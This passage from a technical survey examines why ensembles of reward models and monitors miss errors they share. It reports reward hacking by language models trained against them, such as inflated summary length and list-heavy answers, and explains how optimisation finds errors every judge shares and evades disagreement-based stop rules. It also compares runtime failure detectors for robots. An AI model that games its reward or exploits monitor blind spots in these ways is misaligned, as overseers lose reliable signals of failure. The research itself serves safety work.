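In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) directly tested Gleave and Irving's suspicion. They pretrained five language models with different random seeds at each of three sizes, then fine-tuned each model five times per task, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. Some ensembles combined models with different pretraining, and others combined models that differed only in fine-tuning.

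All 25 reward models were about equally accurate on data like their training data, but they diverged once a language model started optimising for one of them. Two reward models with different pretraining disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 responses was best. The gap between models with different pretraining did not disappear at larger sizes.

In one summarisation test, the reward models chose the best of many candidate summaries, and a larger reward model compared the winners with ordinary summaries. Summaries chosen by a single model won 85.3% of the comparisons on average. Ensembles that differed only in fine-tuning reached 87.3%, and those with different pretraining reached 90%. Ensembling therefore helped, and different pretraining helped more, but neither was enough to stop several kinds of reward hacking:

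- An assistant trained to be helpful began to write about half of its answers as lists, compared with roughly 8% in the human data.
- A summariser trained on human preferences doubled the length of its summaries and copied much more text from the original.
- A summariser trained to be factually accurate wrote shorter summaries and left out numbers.

The reward models in the ensemble all favoured these changes. For instance, people had slightly preferred longer summaries, and each reward model extended that preference to lengths far beyond any in the data. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles can estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad responses but can underestimate it far from the training data, where all the members may extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

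A stop rule based on disagreement would have missed these failures. They are only annoying, but the same mechanism could also cause harmful ones.

### Agreement and error add up to a constant

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out how shared errors affect disagreement. Suppose J judges score a response, and each score is the true quality q plus an error. Assume that constant offsets have been removed and that each judge's error has mean zero and variance σ² over the possible responses. Let ρ be the average correlation between two judges' errors, which is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they always make the same error.

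The variance of the averaged error comes from adding up the J variances and the J(J − 1) covariances, then dividing by J²:

variance of the averaged error = (Jσ² + J(J − 1)ρσ²) / J² = σ²(1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J).

Disagreement is the average squared distance between the judges' scores and their mean. The true quality is part of every score, so it cancels and only the errors matter. A spread of this kind equals the average of the squared errors minus the square of the average error. Its expected value is therefore σ² minus the quantity above:

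expected disagreement = σ²(1 − ρ)(J − 1)/J.

The two always add up to σ². With five judges and σ² = 1, they are:

| Average correlation ρ | Variance of the averaged error | Expected disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.4 | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| 0.8 | 0.84 | 0.16 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0 |

Raising the correlation from 0 to 0.8 makes the average about four times worse but reduces disagreement to a fifth. So someone who compared the ensembles by disagreement would trust the worse one.

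Adding judges hardly helps when their errors are strongly correlated. With ρ = 0.8, fifty judges still leave a variance of about 0.80σ², and no number of judges can bring it below ρσ². The effective number of judges, J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ), is how many independent judges would give an equally good average. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) found an average correlation of 0.391 among nine language-model judges, which makes them equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.18 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. In an audit by Afrin and Shihab, panels of four reward models were equivalent to only about 1.5 independent models.

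Within a single ensemble, disagreement ranks inputs correctly if unfamiliar inputs raise σ² and leave ρ unchanged, because error and disagreement then rise together. That could explain why Gleave and Irving found a positive correlation at all. The ranking can fail when ρ rises too. For example, a familiar input might have σ² = 0.2 and ρ = 0, and an unfamiliar one σ² = 1 and ρ = 0.8. Five judges would have an expected disagreement of 0.16 on both, but the variance of their averaged error would be 0.04 on the first and 0.84 on the second. No threshold on disagreement can separate the two. The reward hacks in *Helping or Herding?* seem to be such cases, since the ensemble members extrapolated in the same direction far from their data.

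### Why the scores alone cannot reveal a shared error

Suppose five reward models score a plan at 0.79, 0.80, 0.81, 0.82 and 0.83. The plan's true value might be 0.81, in which case the largest error is 0.02, or it might be −1, in which case every score is about 1.8 too high. The scores are the same in both cases, and so is anything calculated from them, such as the mean, spread or minimum. A stop rule that uses only the scores must therefore stop the agent in both cases or in neither.

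The general proof by Afrin and Shihab is just as short. Take any amount h, which may differ from one response to the next, add it to the true quality and subtract it from every judge's error. Each score becomes

(q + h) + (error − h) = q + error,

which is what it was before. The scores are therefore equally compatible with a shared error of any size. (Their version requires h to average zero across the responses to a prompt, so that the errors still average zero as assumed.) Collecting more scores from the same judges doesn't help, and neither does a cleverer formula.

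The proof leaves two options, bringing in outside information or making an assumption about the errors. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) takes the second. Its method lowers an action's score when an ensemble of value estimates disagrees or when human ratings vary, and it assumes that the error in the reward never exceeds some function of this uncertainty. If the assumption holds, a cautious enough agent is safe from the error. But the assumption rules out the case where all the estimates and all the raters are wrong in the same way, so it needs evidence from outside the ensemble.

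### How optimisation finds shared errors

The members of an ensemble might share an error on only one response in a million. That error would hardly matter if responses were drawn at random, but an agent that optimises for the ensemble's score is effectively searching for that response.

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) shows how strong this effect can be. RLHF usually includes a penalty of strength λ for moving away from the original model. The best policy under that penalty multiplies the original probability of each response by e^(reward/λ), then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Suppose two responses are equally good and were equally likely under the original model, but the ensemble's average score for one of them is too high by 1. The new policy writes the overrated response 2.7 times as often as the other if λ =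 1, and 148 times as often if λ = 0.2.

Averaging protects well against an error made by only one member. If one reward model out of five overrates a response by 1, the average is too high by 0.2, and with λ = 0.2 the ratio is 2.7. If all five overrate it by 1, the ratio is 148. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that as the number of independently trained reward models grows, the policy approaches the one that is best for their average reward. Independent errors shrink in proportion to one over the square root of the number of models, but shared errors remain.

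Choosing the best of K candidates is a milder kind of search. Afrin and Shihab show that if the averaged errors have tails no heavier than those of a bell curve with variance v, the winner's score overstates its quality by at most √(2v ln K) on average, apart from any constant offset. For the two extreme ensembles discussed above, with v of 0.20 and 0.84, the limits are 1.2 and 2.4 with 32 candidates, and 1.7 and 3.4 with 1,000. Because the limit rises slowly with K, a modest search already allows most of the overstatement that a much larger one would.

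Penalising disagreement during training can make an agent favour shared errors even more. Suppose two worthless responses both have a true score of 0. One of five reward models scores the first at 5 and the others score it at 0, so its mean is 1 and its standard deviation is 2. All five score the second at 1. The two means are equal, but subtracting the standard deviation gives −1 for the first response and 1 for the second, so an agent trained on the penalised score learns to write the second. The agent then avoids the bad response that disagreement would have flagged and writes one that all five models agree on, so the same ensemble will probably be less useful later as a stop signal.

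But optimisation can also increase disagreement. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained a summariser against one reward model, the other reward models agreed less and less about its output, especially when the penalty λ was weak. An alarm based on their disagreement could have given a warning.

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimism's Paradox*, report something similar for a language model trained against the average of three reward models. Across three starting points, average disagreement rose from 1.80 to 2.03 to 2.09, while their measure of damage from reward hacking rose from 31 to 43 to 146. They suggest that the model quickly found responses that fooled some of the reward models but not all. This is weak evidence, because three measurements fall into a predicted order by chance one time in six. Also, the gap they use to detect hacking was negative for most of the training,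 which by their definition means the learned reward had risen less than the true one, relative to where each began.

### Making the members differ

The most obvious remedy is to build ensembles from models with separate pretraining. The best evidence for this comes from Eisenstein and colleagues, whose results improved in most tests. It is expensive because each member needs its own pretraining run. Their five models had different starting weights and were pretrained on different parts of one large text collection, but they shared an architecture and much the same kind of text. Combining models from different developers would give more variety at little cost, but Afrin and Shihab cite studies that found correlated failures across large model families too.

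Giving each member different data has helped less. In Gleave and Irving's experiments, training each member on a separate random sample of the comparisons slightly raised the correlation between disagreement and error, but the difference could have been due to chance. Sampling the same comparisons differently preserves whatever bias they contain. If people slightly prefer long summaries, nearly every random half of their comparisons will show that preference.

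Reward models trained on different kinds of feedback might disagree more where they are wrong. In *Helping or Herding?*, the reward models trained on human preferences favoured summaries that were too long, and those trained on factual accuracy favoured ones that were too short. An ensemble with both kinds would probably disagree about summaries at either extreme. But its members would also disagree because they were trained for different goals, which would cause false alarms on ordinary summaries.

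Engineers can also train the members to disagree. For value estimates, Osband and colleagues do this with random prior functions, and An and colleagues do it with a penalty on matching slopes. *RewardUQ* includes a version for reward models, with several small output networks on top of one language model. A penalty keeps each output network close to its random starting weights, so training changes it only as much as needed to fit the data.

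Forcing the members apart can restore the warning if the data don't cover a situation and the members all happen to extrapolate in the same way. But if the data are misleading, every member that fits them well will learn the same error, and the extra variety will appear somewhere else. Small output networks also all receive the same summary of the input from one language model, so they can all miss the same dangerous detail, as the three predictors did on Khan and Šiljak's slippery floor.

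It is also unclear how much an agent gains from using its ensemble's disagreement. In one audit, Afrin and Shihab had five judges choose among 32 answers to each of 120 school mathematics problems. On average, the ensemble picked a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than a single judge and overstated the quality of its choices less. Taking the lowest score or subtracting a penalty for disagreement was not detectably better than the plain average. But the model that wrote the answers got only 3% of them right, so the test could have missed a moderate benefit.

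### Checks from outside the ensemble

The scores can't reveal an error that all the reward models share, so someone has to check them against something else. Some tasks allow an exact check. For example, before an agent deletes the old table after a database migration, it can compare every record with the new copy. The comparison will show any missing records, even if every reward model approved the deletion.

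Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest that a robot could use its uncertainty to ask the designer follow-up questions. Asking about lava would settle whether to cross it, and asking about the pot of gold would keep the robot from avoiding the gold. But the robot asks only about things it is uncertain of, so its questions won't reveal an error that all its candidate rewards share. To find shared errors, someone also has to check cases where the ensemble agrees, chosen either at random or because the step would be irreversible.

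Many tasks have no exact check, so a stronger model or a person has to score the result, and this checker's mistakes distort the measurement. Suppose the true variance of the ensemble's averaged error is 0.20, and the checker makes unrelated errors with a variance of 0.50. Subtracting the checker's score from each judge's score puts the same checker error into every difference, so it looks exactly like an error the judges share. The measured variance is then 0.20 + 0.50 = 0.70, which makes the ensemble look much worse than it is.

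Afrin and Shihab show that two checkers can solve this problem if their errors are unrelated to each other and to the judges' errors. The engineer measures the ensemble's error once against each checker and calculates the covariance between the two measurements. On average, the checkers' errors cancel out, leaving the true variance of 0.20.

That independence is hard to find. When Afrin and Shihab compared two learned checkers from different model families, the rank correlation between their scores was 0.42 on mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts. On the open-ended prompts, one checker tended to give higher scores to responses that the other scored lower, so at least one of them was a poor guide to quality. Eisenstein and colleagues used a larger reward model as a checker, but it was not fully independent because it had been trained on the same human comparisons as the ensemble.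 A separate language model that had not been trained on those comparisons detected more reward hacking.

Checking also takes a lot of data if the aim is a guarantee. Afrin and Shihab derived a limit on how far a search can exploit an ensemble, calculated from pairs of answers that outside checkers have scored. They tried it on mathematics problems, where one of the two checkers tested whether each answer exactly matched the correct one. With 80 pairs, the limit was no tighter than the range of possible scores. They estimate that a useful limit would need about 100,000 pairs.

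## Which other signals can trigger a stop?

A software agent may be able to compare every record before deleting a table, but a robot in the middle of a movement can rarely run such an exact check. Researchers have therefore looked for signals that an agent can compute at every step without value estimates or reward models. Some train a classifier on labelled failures, which predicts failure directly but mostly recognises kinds of failure already recorded. Others measure the agent's uncertainty about the next state or which action to take. These signals need few or no recorded failures but mostly detect unfamiliar situations, many of which are harmless.

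### Classifiers trained on labelled catastrophes

Kenton and colleagues' blocker, a classifier, learned from falls into simulated lava. Outside a simulator, someone has to prevent catastrophes while training examples for the classifier are being collected. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) had a person oversee an agent for four hours as it learned Atari games, and block catastrophic actions. They then trained a classifier to imitate the person's decisions so that it could take over the oversight.

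When the catastrophes were simple, this scheme prevented all of them without affecting the agent's learning. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent failed because of catastrophic forgetting, in which training on new experience overwrites what a network learned earlier. Forgetting is a particular problem for safety because an agent that has learned to avoid a danger stops collecting examples of it. A separate classifier that stays fixed after training doesn't have this problem.

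The main drawback is the amount of human time required. Saunders and colleagues extrapolated to harder environments and concluded that the scheme would need an infeasible amount of labour. Suppose a classifier needs 500 labelled near-catastrophes and the agent has one every hour. Someone then has to watch for 500 hours, or longer if the agent improves and approaches danger less often.

Later work has used the same kind of data in other ways. *Efficiently Combining Human Demonstrations and Interventions for Safe Training of Autonomous Systems* (2018) describes a system by Hilleli and El-Yaniv in which a classifier detects unsafe states and control then passes to a safe policy learned from a person's demonstrations. *UniIntervene++* (2026) describes a method called RLIF that gives the agent a negative reward whenever a person starts to intervene. The agent can learn from this reward even if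 the person's correction is poor.

Failed runs are easier to collect for vision-language-action (VLA) models, robot policies that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. According to *SAFE* (2025), they succeed up to 80–90% of the time on familiar tasks but only 30–60% on new ones. SAFE is a classifier that uses the policy's internal features, the numbers in its last layer before it produces a movement. When the researchers plotted these features for one policy, those from failing runs moved into the same region across different tasks. In one example, the features entered that region after the robot dropped a pot.

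SAFE's network has only one or two layers, and training it takes a single label per run, success or failure. Its best version had an average AUC of 0.78 across four combinations of policy and simulator on tasks missing from its training data, compared with 0.81 on familiar tasks.

However, SAFE's training uses a single label per run, so it treats every step of a failed run as a failure, even if the robot grasped a carrot correctly and failed only at putting it in a bowl. In *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, Park, Li and colleagues (2026) instead train the classifier so that the highest score in a failed run exceeds the highest score in a successful one. A second training term finds the point where a failed run's score rises most sharply and pushes the average score after that point above the average before it.

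The scores here are balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successful runs left alone, so guessing scores 0.5. On two sets of new tasks with a real robot arm, the classifier scored 0.91 and 0.97, compared with 0.80 and 0.88 for the better version of SAFE. In simulation, it scored 0.84, while a general vision-language model that monitored the run to detect whether the robot had failed scored 0.71. The classifier took about a millisecond per step and the vision-language model more than two seconds.

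A classifier is most likely to miss failures unlike those in its training data. In one simulator, Park and colleagues' classifier scored 0.86 on familiar tasks but 0.71 on new ones. The labels also cover only whether the robot completed the task, so a run in which it finishes the job but breaks something irreplaceable could count as a success.

### Disagreement about the next state

A world model predicts how an action will change the agent's surroundings. An ensemble of world models can disagree about the next state even when nobody has defined a reward, and the agent can compute this disagreement for a plan before carrying it out.

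Zhang, Cheung and colleagues (2020), in *Cautious Adaptation For Reinforcement Learning in Safety-Critical Settings*, used such an ensemble in a system called CARL. The agent first practises in many simulated environments that differ in some hidden way, such as the width of the car it drives. Each member of the ensemble learns to predict the next state and the probability that it is catastrophic. In a new environment, the agent gives each candidate plan A a score

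R(A) − λ × g(A),

where R(A) is the plan's average predicted reward and λ sets the strength of the penalty. To compute g(A), the agent takes the share of ensemble members that predict a catastrophe at each step and adds up these shares over the plan. If one member in five predicts a crash at a single step, the penalty is 0.2λ. Under the pessimistic rule for value estimates, that one prediction could stop the agent by itself.

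In the driving task, the agent practised with cars up to 0.1 units wide and then had to turn a corner in a car twice that width. CARL was the only method to complete the turn, and it collided much less often than the others. It drove more slowly and swung wide. In a pole-balancing task, though, caution only delayed the accident. The agent trained with poles up to 0.8 units long, and nearly every method failed in every episode at lengths of 1.5 or more.

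Zhang and colleagues also tested a version without catastrophe labels, which judged each plan by the worst half of its predicted rewards. It did much worse in two of the four tasks. When a robot hand had to rotate two balls in its palm, this version dropped them more often than an agent with no caution. So uncertainty about the next state was most useful when combined with a learned definition of catastrophe. If every plan looks dangerous, a CARL agent still carries out the best one available, so CARL is not a complete stop rule.

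Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, added a threshold and a fallback. Their system, UNISafe, is a safety filter, which checks the actions of another policy (or of a person at the controls) and overrides the dangerous ones. It works as follows:

1. A world model compresses the camera images into a latent state z, a list of numbers that summarises the scene, and predicts how z changes with each action.
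2. A classifier trained on labelled failures gives each latent state a safety margin ℓ(z), which is negative for a failure.
3. An ensemble of predictors gives the disagreement u about the latest change. The system replaces the margin with min{ℓ(z), κ(ε − u)}, where κ is a positive constant, so any disagreement above the threshold ε also counts as a failure.
4. A safety value V(z) estimates the lowest margin the robot would meet from z onwards if it did its best to stay safe.
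5. If V after a proposed action is at or below a small number δ, a fallback policy acts instead.

The fourth step lets the filter act on disagreement before the agent reaches it. Suppose δ is 0.1 and the safest route after an action has margins of 0.6, 0.3, 0.05 and 0.4. V is then 0.05, which is below δ, so the fallback takes over immediately, even though the next state has a margin of 0.6.

Seo and colleagues also separate disagreement from ordinary randomness. Each predictor outputs a bell curve over the next latent state. They measure disagreement as the entropy, or overall spread, of the combined prediction minus the average entropy of the individual ones. If every predictor gives the same wide curve, the result is zero, because the predictors agree about how random the outcome is. If two predictors give equally narrow curves that don't overlap, the result is log 2, or about 0.69. With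 K predictors, it cannot exceed log K, however far apart their predictions are.

They first tested the filter on a simulated car whose 1,000 training runs never entered the danger zone. The filter still recognised 95% of unsafe states and 93% of safe ones. The threshold mattered a great deal. Raising it by 0.3 reduced the share of unsafe states that the filter recognised from 95% to 43%. (Seo and colleagues set the original threshold by conformal prediction.)

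In a harder test, a simulated robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without toppling the top one. These are the results over 1,000 starting positions:

| Safety filter | Success | Failure | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% |
| Known failures only | 68% | 30% | 1% |
| Known failures and ensemble disagreement | 72% | 20% | 8% |
| Known failures and total variance | 54% | 18% | 28% |

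The second and third rows differ only in whether the filter uses disagreement, so comparing them is a cleaner test of disagreement than most of the experiments with value estimates. Using disagreement prevented about a third of the remaining failures. The cruder measure in the fourth row, which doesn't separate out randomness, prevented slightly more failures, but the robot often didn't finish. Even the better filter overrode the robot 38% of the time, and one attempt in five still failed.

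Seo and colleagues also used the UNISafe filter on a real robot playing Jenga, with a world model trained on 720 recorded runs, 90 of them failures. They replayed 50 sequences of actions that had made the tower collapse, and it collapsed less often with UNISafe than with a filter that ignored disagreement. But the method assumes that the robot starts in a safe and familiar state and that no unknown disturbance occurs.

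### Comparing predictions with what happens

Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, tested what happens when that assumption fails. They trained world models on a simulated car, then added a slippery zone where the car moved 1.5 times as fast. UNISafe's disagreement score was about the same inside the zone as outside it and stayed below the threshold until the car crashed. The predictors had all learned the same normal physics, so they made the same wrong prediction, much as Khan and Šiljak's did on their slippery floor.

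A signal calculated from value estimates also failed. A filter called ACoFi compares its safety value with the target used to train it, and becomes more cautious if the two differ. After the car entered the slippery zone, this difference stayed at zero for several steps. The value function was trained inside the faulty world model, so its estimates were consistent with each other but wrong about the real car.

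Cao and Bansal instead measure the error directly. At each step, the system compares the latent state that the world model predicted, ẑ, with the latent state z that it infers from the new camera image:

e = ‖z − ẑ‖.

One method uses recent errors to set a radius around the robot's next predicted state, finds the lowest safety value within that radius, and lets the fallback take over if this value is too low. A large error therefore stops the robot only if an error of that size could put the robot in danger.

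The system adjusts the radius with the aim that errors exceed it a fraction α of the time, set to 20% in these experiments. After each such error, or surprise, it lowers its working value of α by 0.04, which widens the radius. After each step without a surprise, it raises the value by 0.01. Five surprises in a row bring the value from 0.20 to 0, which widens the radius to the maximum the designers allow. The system also starts at this maximum because it has no errors to learn from yet.

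In the slippery zone, the error rose as soon as the car sped up, and the new filter steered the car away from the obstacle. The filter was also tested in a simulated task where a robot arm had to move a globe without knocking over a vase, and it had the fewest failures of any filter under normal conditions. When Cao and Bansal mistimed the world model or delayed its images, UNISafe had fewer failures than the new filter, but the robot often stalled and didn't finish, while the new filter had the highest success rate.

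They then ran 480 trials on a real arm that used a dustpan to throw a tomato into a bin, replaying recorded actions with each of four filters. When the recorded throw was unusually forceful, both UNISafe and the new method prevented many of the failures. When the images were ten frames (two-thirds of a second) old, the best of the other filters prevented only half as many failures as the new method. Ensemble disagreement was therefore useful when the action was unusual, but much less useful when the images looked normal but were out of date.

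This evidence can arrive too late, because the agent gets it only after acting. The car still had room to turn after its first unexpected observation because the slippery zone began some distance before the obstacle. But if an agent deletes the only copy of a table, its first unexpected observation is that the records are gone. Starting with maximum caution helps a little, but an agent that has worked for a while without surprises will be less cautious by the time it reaches the irreversible step.

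Prediction error also includes ordinary randomness. In one trial, it jumped because a tomato bounced chaotically in a dustpan. It can also miss a danger that the latent state leaves out, because the prediction and the observation can then match perfectly.

The method's statistical guarantee is weak over short runs. With the settings used for the simulated arm, it guarantees with 95% confidence that the fraction of steps with errors larger than the radius is at most 0.30 + 17/T, where T is the number of steps. Over 100 steps, that allows 47%. The guarantee covers the size of the errors but not the robot's safety.

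### Disagreement about which action to take

Disagreement among an ensemble of policies about which action to take can also trigger a stop. *EnsembleDAgger* uses this signal, and Hoque and colleagues' *ThriftyDAgger* uses it as a novelty score. Its advantage is that the policies need only demonstrations, not rewards, a world model or recorded failures. *ThriftyDAgger* also adds a risk score, which requires examples of success and failure.

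Keller, Bloße and colleagues (2026), in *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies*, examined what such disagreement detects in a modern robot policy. Their policy starts from random noise and refines it over ten steps into a sequence of movements. To measure disagreement, they compared how two separately trained copies refined their movements. Tasks with more disagreement had lower success rates, with a rank correlation of 0.75. But the number of training demonstrations for each task predicted its success rate better, at 0.82.

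Within a single task, the signal was barely better than chance at predicting which starting positions would lead to failure, with an AUC of 0.55. This was partly because 44% of the variation in outcomes came from repeated runs of the same starting position. When Keller and colleagues changed the lighting, the instruction or other inputs, the AUC rose to 0.75. Disagreement therefore indicated which tasks and conditions the robot had practised, but was little help in predicting which of several ordinary attempts would fail.

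Another signal uses only one policy and takes less compute than comparing two. It measures how far the policy's current internal features lie from those in its training demonstrations, and it did about as well as the two-policy comparison. Scoring 500 starting positions took 0.8 minutes of GPU time with the fastest version of the one-policy signal, compared with 39 minutes for the two-policy comparison.

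Neither kind of signal reliably separates unfamiliar conditions from harmful ones. Some changes that the best single-policy score detected almost perfectly reduced the success rate by less than 20 percentage points, while others made the robot fail every time. Changes to the scene that the score detected only moderately well reduced the success rate by about 40 points.

An overall score can also respond only weakly to a change in a single input. When Keller and colleagues shifted the robot's reported hand position by 3 centimetres, the two-policy signal detected the shift with an AUC of only 0.62. A detector that used only the robot's reported state detected it every time. An engineer who knows which sensor matters most may get better results by monitoring that sensor separately.

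### When varied actions are equally good

Many robot policies are generative, so they can produce different movements from the same camera image. Sampling several movements from one policy takes less compute than training several policies, but a wide spread of samples doesn't always indicate uncertainty. A robot that learned from people who passed an obstacle on either side may produce both routes. These can be equally good, like the routes in Eilers and colleagues' grid, although their average can lead straight into the obstacle. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, which introduced a detector called FIPER, gives the example of a robot that can stack three blocks in six different arrangements.

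FIPER therefore uses entropy instead of variance. It divides the range of possible movements into bins and measures how widely the samples spread across them. In this invented example, a robot samples ten steering directions, from −1 for hard left to +1 for hard right, and sorts them into ten bins:

| Ten sampled directions | Variance | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| All hard right | 0 | 0 |
| Five hard left, five hard right | 1.00 | 0.69 |
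| Spread evenly from −0.9 to 0.9 | 0.33 | 2.30 |

Variance is highest for the robot with two clear options, although the robot with no clear plan is the one that should worry an engineer. Entropy is highest for the robot with no clear plan, but it only partly solves the problem because it is still higher for two good options than for one. Both measures are zero if all ten samples head straight for the obstacle.

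Another signal is whether a policy keeps to its plan. A robot policy usually plans several movements ahead and replans before it has carried them all out, so successive plans overlap. A method called STAC compares the overlapping parts. It can give a false alarm when the robot settles on one of several good options, because the new plan then differs from the earlier mixture of options. In the FIPER experiments, STAC did worst on tasks of this kind.

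### Signals from a single policy

Sampling movements from a policy changes the random noise but not the policy's weights, so it mostly measures variety in behaviour that the policy has learned. To detect a lack of knowledge, researchers have tried varying the network itself. One way to do this is dropout, but it was unreliable in Sedlmeier and colleagues' experiments and is hard to apply to large robot policies trained without it.

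*Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* makes small random changes to the weights instead. It compares the movements proposed by the original policy, which still controls the robot, and by four altered copies. All five use the same random noise, so only their weights differ. If the training data closely determine the right movement, these changes should make little difference; otherwise, the proposed movements should diverge.

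Each change is a strength σ multiplied by the product of two thin random matrices, which saves memory. The best strength varied widely: it was 0.6 for one policy in simulation, 0.05 for another, and 0.1 on a real robot. There, a strength of 0.3 reduced the AUC to 0.40, which is worse than guessing. The method needs no further training, but the researchers used ten recorded failures on the real robot to choose its strength. The copies are also much more similar to each other than the members of an ordinary ensemble are, so they probably share more errors.

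Novelty scores measure how unusual a policy's input is, without requiring changes to the policy. In a common method, random network distillation, an engineer trains one network to copy the outputs of a fixed random network on data from successful runs. The copy should be accurate on familiar inputs and poor on unfamiliar ones, so its error serves as the score. FIPER applies this method to the policy's summary of the camera image, so that the score responds less to details the policy ignores.

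Such a score needs only successful runs and takes little compute. But it can't detect a failure in a familiar-looking situation, such as a fumbled grasp of a familiar cup at the moment it happens. It also gives a false alarm in any new situation the policy can handle. FIPER reduces these false alarms by adding up scores over a short recent period, since a robot can often cope with one odd image but not a long series.

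### Testing the signals on the same tasks

Several studies have compared these signals. In *SAFE*, the classifier trained on failures did best on new tasks, with an AUC of 0.78. The best method based on distance from recorded runs fell from 0.81 on familiar tasks to 0.74 on new ones, and random network distillation fell from 0.75 to 0.66. The variance among ten sampled actions was a weaker signal on familiar tasks, at 0.71, but it scored the same on new ones, probably because it doesn't learn what a particular task should look like.

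Park and colleagues found an even steeper drop for a distance-based method, whose balanced accuracy fell from 0.67 to 0.51. The methods that sampled several actions generally did worse than the classifiers. So if an engineer has recorded failures, a classifier trained on them seems to be the best of these signals, at least for failures of the same general kind.

FIPER compares failure detectors that need no examples of failure. Across five tasks, entropy alone had an average balanced accuracy of 0.74 and novelty alone 0.67. Requiring both to pass their thresholds raised the average to 0.78. With the most sensitive type of threshold, this combination caught 91% of failures but flagged 35% of successful runs. Raising an alarm when either signal passed its threshold caught every failure but flagged 95% of successful runs.

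The study of weight perturbation used 6,000 simulated runs in which the researchers had moved objects or changed their appearance or surroundings. It also included 50 runs of a real robot that had learned to pick up a green cup and now had to pick up a black one. The AUCs were:

| Signal | Simulation | Real robot |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from clusters of familiar features | 0.63 | 0.82 |
| Random network distillation | 0.74 | 0.95 |
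| Entropy of sampled actions | 0.84 | 0.72 |
| Variance of sampled actions | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| Disagreement after weight perturbation | 0.87 | 0.86 |

The novelty score ranked fourth in simulation and first on the real robot. The researchers suggest that with one task and little variety, anything unfamiliar is more likely to be a sign of failure. In simulation, many runs that looked unfamiliar succeeded. The real test had only 20 failures, so some of the differences could also be due to chance.

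Confident errors were the hardest to detect. In one simulated set, the researchers moved the objects and the robot succeeded only 21% of the time. The variance of sampled actions had an AUC of 0.48, no better than guessing, and weight perturbation had an AUC of 0.64. The policy may have been repeating movements memorised from training. In another test with moved objects, it carried a bowl to where the plate used to be.

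There are two reasons to be careful with these rankings. In all four studies, the researchers had designed the method with the best average themselves. Most of the failures were unfinished tasks rather than irreversible mistakes. The experiments with world models come closer to irreversible steps, because they counted toppled blocks, crashes and spilled tomatoes, but nobody has compared all of these signals on failures of that kind.

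### What each signal needs and misses

| Signal | Data needed | Cost | Characteristic miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier of failures or catastrophes | Labelled failures and successes | Collecting the failures; about a millisecond per step to run | A kind of failure missing from the labels |
| Disagreement about the next state | Recorded actions and their results, plus labels for known dangers | Training a world model and an ensemble; about 17 milliseconds per step in Cao and Bansal's test | A hidden change that every predictor gets wrong in the same way |
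| Observed prediction error | The same, plus live observations | About 40 milliseconds per step in the same test | A step whose first visible effect is the catastrophe |
| Disagreement among policies | Demonstrations | Training and running at least two policies | A wrong action that all the policies favour |
| Variance or entropy of sampled actions | Successful runs, to set the threshold | Several samples per decision | A wrong movement that the policy repeats consistently |
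| Dropout | A network trained with dropout | Several passes through the network per decision | An unfamiliar input that barely changes the output |
| Weight perturbation | Successful runs, and some failures to choose the strength | Several passes through the policy per decision | An error that survives small changes to the weights |
| Novelty score | Successful runs | One small extra network | A failure in a familiar-looking situation |

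## Does the alarm come in time, and is stopping safe?

A signal can predict a catastrophe correctly and still fail to prevent it, either because it goes off too late or because the fallback it triggers doesn't help. AUC and balanced accuracy don't measure either problem, so the timing of the alarm and the agent's response need their own tests.

### The last avoidable moment

Suppose a delivery robot rolls at 1 metre per second towards a staircase 3 metres away. It needs half a metre to brake.

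| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2.2 s | The alarm goes off |
| 2.5 s | Last moment at which braking still works |
| 2.8 s | The brakes come on, after a response delay of 0.6 seconds |
| About 3.0 s | The robot goes over the edge |

The alarm was correct, and it came about 0.8 seconds before the fall. But its lead time, the time left until the last avoidable moment, was only 0.3 seconds. Stopping works only if

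lead time ≥ response delay.

Researchers usually measure a warning's lead time up to the visible failure, because that is easy to see in a recording. This overstates the lead time by however long the failure had already been unavoidable, which is half a second in the staircase example and the whole jump in CoinRun.

The last moment when an agent can still avoid the harm also depends on its fallback. A robot that can swerve has longer to decide than one that can only brake. A software agent often has more time than either, because the harm doesn't happen while it waits. An agent about to delete a database table, for example, can avoid the deletion until it sends the command, and it can usually pause before then for as long as someone needs to check.

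### Learning which states are irreversible

One way to get the timing right is to learn where the point of no return lies. In PAINT, Xie and colleagues' method from *When to Ask for Help*, a person labels states as reversible or irreversible. The person doesn't have to label every state, because if the agent can't get back from one state, it can't get back from any state that follows. Each run therefore has at most a single point where states become irreversible, and a binary search can find it. In a run of 500 steps, the person first labels step 250. If that state is reversible, any irreversible states come later, so the person labels step 375 next. About nine labels are enough to classify every state in the run. In a maze with trenches that the agent couldn't leave, 3,260 labels covered 200,000 states.

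PAINT uses these labels to change the value estimates. Any action that leads into an irreversible state gets the value

(R_min − ε) / (1 − γ),

which is what the agent would collect if it received slightly less than the worst possible reward forever. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, with ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, that value is −10, whereas no action that keeps the agent among reversible states is worth less than 0. The agent therefore learns to avoid the point of no return even if the task reward never mentions it.

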